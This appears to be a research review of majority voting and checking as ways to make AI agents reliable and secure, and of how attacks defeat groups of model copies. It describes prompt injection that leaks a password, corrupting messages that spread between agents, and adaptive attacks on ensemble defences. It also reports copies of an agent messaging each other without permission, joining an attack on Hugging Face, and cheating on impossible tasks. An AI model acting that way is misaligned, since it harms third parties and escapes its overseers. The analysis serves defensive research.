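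- Capability increases overall if *c*Δ′ is greater than *r*Δ, which means that *c*/*r* must be above Δ/Δ′.
- The failure rate changes by a factor of (R′)ᶜ/Rʳ. It falls overall if *c* log R′ is less than *r* log R, which means that *c*/*r* must be below log R/log R′.

Some ratio of rounds meets both conditions exactly when Δ/Δ′ is less than log R/log R′. Rearranged, this is Christiano's condition:

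Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

If the logarithms are base 10, the left side is the capability gained for each tenfold increase in failures, and the right side is the capability lost for each tenfold decrease.

If R = 100, Δ = 1, R′ = 10 and Δ′ = 2, the left side is 2 and the right side is ½, so the condition holds. One round of each increases capability by 1 and divides the failure rate by 10. After ten rounds of each, capability is up by 10 and the failure rate is ten billion times lower.

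If the vote only halves the failure rate, so that R = 2, and the other numbers stay the same, the right side becomes 3.3 and the condition fails. Offsetting the increase in the failure rate from one round of capability amplification takes more than three votes, which reduce capability by more than three units when the round added only two. The designer can still make the system more capable or more reliable, but no mixture of rounds does both.

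Existing agents may not meet this threshold. The MADBench results suggested that five GPT-4o agents fail about 0.74 times as often as one, which makes R about 1.35. Undoing a tenfold increase in failures would then take eight nested levels of voting, with about 390,000 agents. Newer models did better on that benchmark.

There is no agreed unit for capability, so Δ and Δ′ are hard to measure. The four numbers may also change as the agents improve. For instance, if bad agents get better at misleading good ones faster than good ones get better at noticing, R will fall from one round to the next. Christiano thought the condition was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". He added that, in practice, capability amplification must also be efficient enough to supply the reward signal for training.

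### When a low enough failure rate solves the problem

In an ordinary majority vote, R grows as the error rate ε shrinks. The vote turns ε into about 3ε², so R is about 1/(3ε), which is 33 for an error rate of 1% and about 333,000 for one in a million. The capability lost, Δ, is the same in either case, so the loss per tenfold reduction, Δ/log R, approaches zero as ε shrinks. Christiano's condition is therefore sure to hold below some starting failure rate.

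Christiano states this for any reduction from ε to o(ε), meaning that the new rate shrinks as a fraction of the old one as ε approaches zero. Some fixed number of capability rounds recovers the capability lost in the vote, and those rounds multiply the failure rate by some constant. If ε is small enough, the vote reduces the failure rate by a larger factor than that constant.

For example, suppose a vote lowers capability by five units, and each capability round raises it by two units but multiplies the failure rate by ten. Three capability rounds after a vote leave a net gain of one unit but multiply the failure rate by 1,000. The full cycle therefore turns a failure rate of ε into about 3,000ε², which is an improvement only if ε starts below one in 3,000.

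| Cycles completed | Failures per million if ε starts at one in 10,000 | Failures per million if ε starts at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 0.02 | Almost every decision fails |

If the vote instead divides every failure rate by ten, no starting rate is low enough. It would take three votes to offset the three capability rounds, which would lose fifteen units when the rounds gained only six. Even an agent that began with one failure in a billion decisions would become unreliable, but after more cycles.

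Christiano expected this second kind of reduction, from ε to a constant fraction of ε, because good agents will sometimes fail to agree or fail to spot a bad proposal. A fixed *q* above zero has this effect in the three-agent vote. The plan can still work with a constant factor if the factor is large and the vote takes little compute, as when R was 100. Christiano hoped the constant could be very good.

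A fixed additional chance η of error in every vote can cancel even the squared reduction. In the example, a cycle turns ε into about 3,000ε² + 1,000η, which can be smaller than ε only if η is below one in 12 million. A well-tested counting program could plausibly be that accurate. If imperfect training adds the error right after the vote, the same limit applies, but it would be far harder to meet or even to check.

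### Exponential and polynomial gains

It is also unclear how quickly extra computation makes neural networks reliable. Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) discusses how to avoid a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals. A commenter replied that AI systems are unreliable even at the tasks they were built for, so they would probably be unreliable at deceiving people too.

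The commenter observed that if a randomised algorithm runs *k* times and takes the majority answer, its error falls exponentially with *k*. But scaling up a neural network with *k* times as much computation reduces its error only like *k*^(−α), where α is less than 1. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion takes about 290 extra runs, by the bound for an algorithm that is right two thirds of the time. A neural network with α = ½ would need 10¹⁴ times as much computation. The commenter therefore expected AI to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive before it did its existing tasks with 99.9% reliability.

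Karnofsky answered that people are also quite unreliable, but become highly reliable when it matters by putting in more effort, consulting one another and setting up checks. A capable AI might use the same methods, including to deceive people reliably. The commenter agreed that AI systems would probably learn to adjust their effort, but knew of no way to make the extra effort grow only logarithmically. Karnofsky still doubted that avoiding detection would require a huge amount of computation, partly because many suspicious incidents are ambiguous and a deceiver doesn't have to be perfect.

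Scaling up a model is different from asking the same model many times, so the commenter's comparison doesn't show that voting fails for neural networks. Models that spend more computation on harder questions have since become common, so inference-time computation (computation used to answer a question after training) is now a practical way to improve reliability, though it doesn't guarantee the exponential rate.

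For example, suppose a model's error rate varies across questions, spread evenly between 0 and 50%, and its votes on each question are independent. On every question, the majority's error falls exponentially as the number of votes *k* grows. But the remaining errors come increasingly from questions with error rates near 50%, so the average error over all questions falls only polynomially, as about 0.4/√*k* (α = ½). That is about 4% with 100 votes and 0.4% with 10,000.

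If the system adjusts its effort, as Karnofsky suggested, by stopping early on easy questions and continuing to vote when the count is close, a tenfold improvement takes a little over ten times as many votes instead of a hundred times as many. The rate is still polynomial, and it becomes exponential again only if no question's failure rate is too close to 50%. Christiano's random failures meet that condition.

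Christiano's vote can still have a polynomial rate for another reason. When *q* is fixed, each level of nested groups triples the number of agents and divides failures by R, so *k* agents divide failures by *k*^(log R/log 3). If R is 10, the exponent is 2.1 and a hundredfold reduction takes nine agents. If R is 2, the exponent is 0.63 and the same reduction takes seven levels and 2,187 agents.

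## Have voting and checking made language-model systems reliable?

Voting and checking have made a language-model system reliable on at least one long task. A vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of votes if the failure rate on every question is well below 50%. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a small language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. But the task suited voting unusually well, and the same method fails on a much shorter puzzle that has a few difficult steps. These experiments all concern errors of competence, such as misreading a list, and none involved an agent that had turned against its user.

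### A million steps

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so twenty disks take 1,048,575. Models that write out the whole solution in one go usually fail beyond five or six disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy collapses as the number of moves grows, even when the prompt spells out the algorithm, so at least part of the difficulty is carrying out a long plan.

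Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, has three parts:

1. **Smallest possible subtasks.** Each call to the model makes a single move. The model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the new position, which go to the next call.
2. **Voting.** A program keeps asking for the same move until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
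3. **Discarding suspect outputs.** The program throws away any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asks again.

The subtasks have to be small because answers count as votes for the same result only if they match exactly. If each call made 1,000 moves and got each one right 99% of the time, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and it would take a very long time to get two that matched.

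After comparing several models, the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning. They estimated that it would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models. Every move in the run was correct. With a lead of three votes required, the run needed at least 3.1 million calls, and few steps took many more than three votes.

### How much a lead of *k* achieves

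Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. It contains some number *j* of wrong votes and *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Now switch every vote. The new sequence ends with the rival ahead by *k*, and its probability is the old one multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)^k. That factor is the same for every *j*, so it is also the ratio between the two answers' total chances of winning. One of them must win eventually, so the right answer wins with probability

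1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With *p* = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives a wrong answer about once in 970,000 steps, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps without an error is about 34%. A lead of four gives a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, which raises that chance to about 99%. Each extra vote makes errors 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

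| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | About 21,000 |

This simplified calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every step is equally hard. When gpt-4.1-mini kept its answers short, it made an error on the order of once in a thousand steps. At that rate, a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

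### Errors that came up twice

Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors were independent by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong both times. This is weak evidence, because at an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a one in fifteen chance of happening again, no error would repeat about half the time.

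The full run was a better test. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million steps. When the researchers accepted overlong answers as votes and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong on many more steps. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, often because the model had become confused early on and kept repeating the same arguments. Such answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it removed some of the steps where both votes were wrong.

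One step, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model sometimes took the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. It then moved disk 13 when it should have moved disk 2. Some of these wrong answers wrote disk 13 at one end of the new peg's list and some at the other, so they didn't match and had to compete with each other as well as with the right answer. If the program had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have counted together. (A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected both versions, since each leaves a larger disk on a smaller one, but the filter looked only at length and format.)

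### What the task supplied

Every model call in MAKER's Towers of Hanoi test included a rule for choosing the next move. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step therefore had exactly one right answer. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, describes the result as the execution of a known plan. Christiano's agents would have to find the plan themselves, and they might find several good ones.

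In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the agents do some of the planning. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on each simpler problem. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached a 95% success rate on six-digit numbers. The agents had to judge plans that weren't their own, which is closer to what Christiano needs, though a multiplication problem still has only one correct answer.

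### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again gave the strategy, each call made one move, and the first answer to lead by three votes won.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, this method solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-piece version takes only 195 moves. Nearly all the errors came from a few positions, and in the worst of them the model was wrong more than half the time. If each call has a 40% chance of being right at some step, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. A later call can't correct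 the error, because it receives only the position that resulted.

GPT-5.2 with voting solved the version with 16 pieces on each side in 96% of runs but never solved the shorter version with 15, so length was not the main obstacle.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model look ahead when the first votes disagree. The model then works out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the previous one, and the program takes its votes on the current move from these longer answers. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. But the system looks ahead only after a disagreement, so it doesn't catch a wrong move that every copy makes.

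Voting also helps little when many different answers are right, as is common in programming. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote among five samples raised scores by only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming exercises and 0.5 points on a test of calls to software functions. *DIANOIA*'s method instead runs the code and judges it by the result, which isn't possible with an essay or a business plan.

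### Can copies recognise good work?

If checkers judge each answer separately, good answers don't have to match. Watts and Sokol describe a version they call repeated checking with regeneration in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model writes an answer, and several checkers independently approve or reject it. If too few approve, the program discards the answer and requests a new one.

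They tested this on two failures that they could provoke at will. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, then a user insisted on a wrong answer, and the model ended up wrong in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a message got a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 to leak a password in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers from the same or a similar model, 15.6% of 1,000 approved maths answers were still wrong, and 3.2% of 1,000 approved customer-service replies still leaked the password. The maths answers cost 6.6 times as much as unchecked ones.

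The gain on the password task is smaller than the 22% rate of bad replies in the first small sample suggests. In the main test, 168 of the bot's 1,137 replies (14.8%) were bad, so checking cut leaks by a factor of between four and five. The reported set-up also seems to contain an error. Watts and Sokol state that four of the six checkers had to approve, but with the approval rates they measured, their formula predicts 3.7% wrong maths answers for a threshold of four. Only a threshold of three gives the 15.5% they report as their prediction.

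A single checker approved 73% of right maths answers and 21% of wrong ones. In customer service, a single checker approved 95% of safe replies and 18% of unsafe ones. The checkers therefore caught about four in five bad outputs. In Christiano's three-agent vote, good agents had to catch 59% of bad proposals to break even, and about 95% to reduce *q*, a lone bad agent's chance of winning, to 1/30. The checkers' catch rates fell between these two thresholds. These results came from old models and from bad outputs that nobody had designed to fool the checkers.

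Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied how to recover a right answer that the other agents outvote. Their system breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that splits wherever the agents' reasoning diverges. At each split, an auditor model compares the next few steps of each branch and picks the better supported branch. The researchers trained the auditor on examples chosen so that it couldn't rely on which branch more agents had taken.

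With models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, auditing beat majority voting by an average of about 3.2 percentage points across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents. A model that simply judged the agents' answers did slightly worse than the vote, so locating the disagreement seems to matter. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, the auditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time on school maths problems and 82% of the time on competition problems. The 82% figure could be based on as few as 11 cases, and overall accuracy on the competition problems stayed below 25%, presumably because no agent had the right answer to most of them.

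### When the checker is wrong

Drawing more answers from a model doesn't make up for a checker that approves some wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker passes 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the approved answers are wrong. Drawing more answers raises the chance that at least one is approved, but it doesn't make an approved answer more likely to be right.

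Adding checkers helps if their mistakes vary. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with cost if the output with the highest approval rate is a safe one. If that condition fails, stricter checking increases the share of accepted replies that are bad. Suppose 99% of replies are good and each checker approves them 90% of the time, while the other 1% contain a persuasive falsehood that each checker approves 95% of the time. With one checker, about 1% of the accepted replies are bad. If 50 checkers must all approve, 13% are bad, and if 100 must, 69% are.

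Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their condition when the number of possible replies is huge. They estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would require only 109 times the resources of unchecked output on the maths task and 160 times on the password task, but they extrapolated from at most 100 sample answers per task. A kind of bad answer that appears once in a thousand replies would probably be missing from such a sample, and if the checkers tended to approve it, it could account for most of the remaining failures.

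Checkers can also reject good work. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines groups of agents that search for proofs of open mathematical problems, where there is no reference answer to check against. It traces one failure to a rule that required unanimous approval and counted a checker's malfunction as a rejection, so a single malfunction could block a sound proof. The checkers also caused a problem through the system's memory, because mistaken criticisms saved for later attempts can mislead agents much as text planted by an attacker would.

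### Would this work against a hostile copy?

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that systems like MAKER would be safer as well as more accurate, because each agent sees very little of the world and copies working separately would find it harder to collude. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no copy tried to do harm. If copies turned hostile at random and independently, the others should outvote them on any step with one right answer, but a choice among plans would be harder to protect from them. Watts and Sokol's password test included an attack, but it was a single message aimed at the customer-service bot, and nobody tried to write one that would fool the checkers too.

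## Why do more copies of one agent not stop an attack?

Voting works against failures that strike copies one at a time. An attacker, though, chooses an input because it makes the agent fail, and every copy that reads the input faces the same danger. The objection to defending an agent with more copies of itself runs as follows:

1. Copies of one agent share the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model responds to its input.
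2. An attack works through those weights. It succeeds because of how the model processes the input, not because of bad luck on one run.
3. An input that corrupts one copy therefore corrupts most of the copies that read it.
4. A vote among them returns the corrupted answer.

The first premise is true by definition for copies of one trained model. The second holds for most deliberate attacks, since an attacker who wants a dependable result will look for an input that works repeatedly. But a language model generates text partly at random, so the same input may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The number of copies that fail together therefore has to be measured.

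The last step also requires the corrupted copies to agree, since wrong answers that differ from each other can lose to a minority of right ones. An attacker who controls the corrupted copies' answers can make them all the same.

Copies of one model often fail together even when nobody attacks them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi estimation, the task of making a rough numerical guess at an unfamiliar quantity. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. At a correlation of 0.906, 30 answers count as about 1.1 independent ones. Teams of 30 typically had only 1.7% less error than a single agent.

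Hard questions could explain much of why copies fail together, because any model would tend to get them wrong. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tried to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the model, using copies that observed the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. For two smaller models, difficulty and the model's accuracy accounted for how often three copies were all wrong. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all three were wrong 1.66 times as often as those two factors predicted. Better models may therefore make more errors that are specific to the model and shared by every copy.

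Both papers studied ordinary mistakes, so they support the third premise only indirectly. Copies probably fail together more often under deliberate attack, since the attacker is looking for inputs that cause this.

### Two agents with the same average failure rate

Suppose an erratic agent fails 1% of the time on every input, while a flawed agent always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. If a tester gives each agent 10,000 random inputs, both will fail about 100 times, and the totals won't show which is which. Trying every input twice would distinguish them, because the erratic agent would fail both times on about one input in 10,000, and the flawed agent on one in 100.

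We can take a majority vote of 101 copies, first on random inputs and then on inputs chosen by an adversary who searches for an attack that works and uses it if one exists.

| Who answers, and who picks the input | Erratic agent fails | Flawed agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, random input | 1% | 1% |
| 101 copies, random input | About 10⁻⁷³ | 1% |
| One copy, adversary's input | 1% | 100% |
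| 101 copies, adversary's input | About 10⁻⁷³ | 100% |

The vote practically eliminates the erratic agent's failures, and an adversary can't undo this by choosing inputs, because no input is worse than any other. The vote doesn't help the flawed agent. An adversary who tries random inputs will find a bad one after 100 attempts on average, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 299. The adversary needs only one copy to search, and any bad input found this way will also work on 101 copies or any larger number.

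### Inputs that work some of the time

Many attacks presumably fall between these extremes. Suppose a particular input corrupts each copy that reads it with probability *c*, independently of the other copies. If the corrupted copies all give the attacker's answer and the others all give the right one, the attack succeeds when it corrupts more than half of the copies.

| Chance *c* that the input corrupts one copy | Attack succeeds against 11 copies | Attack succeeds against 101 copies |
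|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8% | 0.001% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 70% | 92% | 99.999% |

Majority voting makes an attack less likely to succeed only when the attacker's input fools a single copy less than half the time. If an input fools one copy 30% of the time, the attacker would have to submit it about 77,000 times, on average, to get it past 101 copies once. But voting helps the attacker when the input fools a single copy more than half the time. An input that fools one copy 55% of the time fools the group of 101 copies 84% of the time.

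An attacker with many tries can search for inputs that are more than 50% likely to corrupt each copy, and a majority vote among copies doesn't stop those. Suppose one candidate input in a hundred has a 10% chance of corrupting a copy, one in ten thousand has a 90% chance, and the rest do nothing. An attacker who tries candidates at random, once each, gets past a single copy after about 920 tries on average. Eleven copies raise this to about 9,700 tries, and 101 copies raise it to about 10,000, where it would stay even with a million copies.

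Voting has made the attack about eleven times harder to find, which helps, but voting can't make it any harder than that. Security amplification needs a method that multiplies the difficulty again in each round. An attacker with a private copy of the model can also search for the attack unobserved and send the group only the finished input.

The designer can make it harder to force an action by requiring more than a simple majority. If the group acts only when at least 90% of the copies approve, an input has to corrupt about 90% of them to force an action. An attack that works on every copy will still succeed. The higher threshold also makes it easier to stop the group from acting, because an attacker only has to corrupt just over 10% of the copies.

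### How one bad copy can corrupt the others

The alignment researcher William Saunders pointed out that copies can get an attack from each other as well as from their own input. An agent that turns against its user, whether by chance or because of something it read, can try to send other copies a harmful message. The more copies a system uses, the more likely it is that at least one will go wrong and start this process.

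A majority of good copies could normally outvote one copy that went wrong by chance. But if the bad copy can write a message that corrupts the copies that read it, one random failure becomes an attack on the whole group, and errors that were independent at the start may no longer be independent when the copies vote.

As in an epidemic, how far the corruption spreads depends on how many copies read a bad copy's messages and how likely each reader is to be corrupted. Suppose each bad copy sends messages to three fresh copies, and each message has a 50% chance of corrupting its reader. Each bad copy then corrupts 1.5 others on average, and the tenth round of messages alone adds about 58 bad copies. If the chance is 20%, each bad copy corrupts only 0.6 others on average, and the spread stops after an average of 2.5 bad copies, including the first.

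Language-model agents are vulnerable to this kind of spread. *Prompt Infection* (2024) argues that harmful messages can spread wherever agents communicate. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they spread faster when agents share the full message history than when each agent sees only a little of it.

In Christiano's three-agent vote, showing every agent the same transcript prevents a traitor from telling different partners different things, but it also delivers a harmful message to all of them at once. Recording the agents' answers before they talk would protect those answers from a traitor, but not from an attack in the question they all read.

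Christiano also worried about a version of the problem with no attacker. A large group of agents repeats some messages and drops others, so the messages most likely to make their readers repeat them will last longest. Over time, these messages might steer the group away from what its user wants. He thought applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably deal with this, but he found the subject confusing and thought the tools for analysing it were missing.

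### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that in July 2026 about 700 copies of an OpenAI agent joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among some 1,200 copies that had begun exchanging messages without permission during a test. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

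About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, and they behaved more uniformly than the overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 suggests. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused altogether, and they found none that tried to alert a human. A majority vote among these agents would probably have approved the attack.

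This fits the premise that copies fail together, but it isn't a clean test of it. No outsider had planted an input to corrupt the agents. They had similar tasks, many of them impossible to complete as intended, and they were reading each other's messages, so shared weights, shared circumstances and mutual influence could each explain some of the agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model that made up roughly the other 5% of the agents, also joined in.

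OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in that test, and only about 1,200 of them joined the exchange of messages. The rest included other models, and agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for a way to cheat, so comparing the two groups proves little. Still, the comparison suggests that a copy's behavior depends on what it encounters as well as on which model it is.

In one episode, an agent asked the group for permission to email a stranger to get access to data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack too. A copy may notice a problem in another copy's proposal that it would overlook in its own work. Christiano's vote relies on this, but we can't tell from one episode how often it happens.

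The investigators had a similar problem when they checked the transcripts. There were too many to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models involved. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule out that it had.

### What a remedy has to change

When an input corrupts every copy that reads it, no copy gives a good answer, so a better voting rule can't help. Stopping the attack requires reducing the number of corrupted answers before the vote, by changing either the copies or what each copy sees.

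Retraining the model to resist known attacks changes all the copies in the same way. It may make bad inputs rarer, but the copies will still fail together on any that remain. A vote helps only if the voters differ in ways that affect whether the attack works. The obvious way to get such differences is to use different models, but these share errors too. Kim and colleagues found more shared error among models built on the same base architecture.

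A designer can also keep the same model and give each copy its own randomly altered version of the input. If fewer than half of the possible versions still corrupt a copy, *c* drops below one half, and adding copies helps again, as it does against random failures. Meta-execution goes further and gives each copy such a small piece of the problem that, if all goes well, no copy reads the attack.

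## Do groups of different models resist adversarial inputs?

Models share many weaknesses, so replacing copies of one model with a group of different models protects less than one might hope. An attack built for one member often works on others, and an attacker who knows the whole group can usually beat it with a little more effort. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, because researchers have attacked and defended them for more than a decade.

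### Adversarial examples and the discovery of transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the change wouldn't mislead a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly, and found a tiny one for every picture they tried. In one set, a well-known classifier labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

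Poor image quality doesn't explain these errors. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although those looked almost normal.

Adversarial examples built for one network can also fool others, even though the many random choices in training could give each network its own weaknesses. Researchers call this effect transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of pictures of digits in half, trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, and showed each network the examples they had built for the others. Between 5% and 26% of the examples fooled a second network. With larger changes to the pictures, the rate was 96% to 98% between the two networks trained on the same half, and 22% to 50% between networks trained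 on different halves. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only about 3% of pictures.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested whether combining networks would average out their weaknesses to adversarial examples. They trained twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. Adversarial examples designed against the whole group made it err 91.1% of the time. Examples designed against just one member worked nearly as well, with the group erring 87.9% of the time.

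Models also tend to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a much simpler classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, so the wrong votes in a group won't necessarily be split among different answers.

The networks in that group were very similar, so a fairer test would mix different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared neural networks with four other methods for classifying digits. Adversarial examples transferred unevenly between methods. Those built for logistic regression, a simple method that weighs each pixel separately, fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. No attack in the comparison fooled the neural network more than 38.27% of the time.

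A vote among all five kinds of model was wrong on 44.14% of the examples built to fool only logistic regression. The vote did much better than its weakest members but worse than the neural network alone. A group can therefore be less reliable than its best member on adversarial inputs, as it can on ordinary ones.

Transfer also lets an attacker develop adversarial examples on their own model before using them on the target. Papernot and colleagues did this against commercial classifiers, fooling Amazon's 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time after sending each service only 800 queries.

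### Why one input fools many models

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that classifiers are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from 784 pixels with weights of equal size. If an attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, all 784 effects add up. If the shifts are random, most of the effects cancel, and their total is typically only √784, or 28, times the effect of one pixel. The deliberate change therefore has about 28 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so the same shifts work on many of them.

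Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. For most pairs of models, even those that used different methods, the boundaries were closer to each other than an ordinary picture was to either one. A change that takes a picture a little way past one model's boundary will therefore often take it past the other's as well.

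They also counted the independent directions in which a small change could fool a model. For one pair of networks, they found an average of 44 such directions for the first network, about 25 of which also worked on the second. Random mixtures of the shared directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, they found about 15 directions for the first network, and only 2 worked on the second, but random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

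These measurements show that models have similar boundaries but don't explain why. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the similarity to the training data. Pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right category. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, even one that a tiny change to the picture can reverse. Two models trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns will fool both.

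Their main experiment isolates the fragile patterns:

1. Take a picture of, say, a dog, and choose another category at random, such as cat.
2. Alter the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier labels it a cat. To a person, it still looks like a dog.
3. Label it "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Do the same with the other pictures, then train a new classifier on the new set only.
5. Test this classifier on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

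The labels in the new training set look random to a person, yet a classifier trained on it was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. On a set of larger pictures, it was right 87.9% of the time. Training on the original pictures gave 95.3% and 96.6%. The tiny alterations must have contained information that is useful for recognising real cats.

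In a harder version, every picture from a category got the same new label, so all the dogs might be labeled cats. Anything the classifier learned from the visible shapes would then lead it to mislabel ordinary pictures. It still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on pictures of this kind. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these pictures, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared fragile patterns. But the explanation is incomplete. They cite another researcher's adversarial examples, which don't rely on such patterns and didn't transfer.

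If shared weaknesses come from the data, the members of a group will still share them even with different designs or random starting points. The members would have to rely on different patterns. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this is possible, at least in an artificial case, by modifying the set of digits so that adversarial examples didn't transfer between a linear classifier and a slightly more complex one.

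### Ensemble defences against attackers who know them

An ensemble combines several models or defences to produce one answer. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They distinguished a static adversary, who uses standard attacks without knowing about the defence, from an adaptive adversary, who knows the defence and designs an attack to get past it.

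One defence, called feature squeezing, gives a classifier the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the classifier's answers differ too much, the defence flags the picture as adversarial. Its designers reported that it was 99.74% accurate at telling adversarial pictures from normal ones when the attack wasn't adapted to the defence. Warren He and colleagues adapted their attack and got past the defence with every picture they tested.

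Another defence combined a general digit classifier with twenty specialists, each trained on some of the ten digits. Its designers had found that the members disagreed about adversarial examples, so disagreement could reveal an attack. He et al. found changes to every picture that made all the relevant members agree on a wrong digit. They also beat a group of three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, any one of which could flag a picture.

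The table shows the average size of the changes He and colleagues had to make to the pictures. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Pictures | Change that fools an undefended classifier | Change that beats the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
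| General classifier with specialists | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

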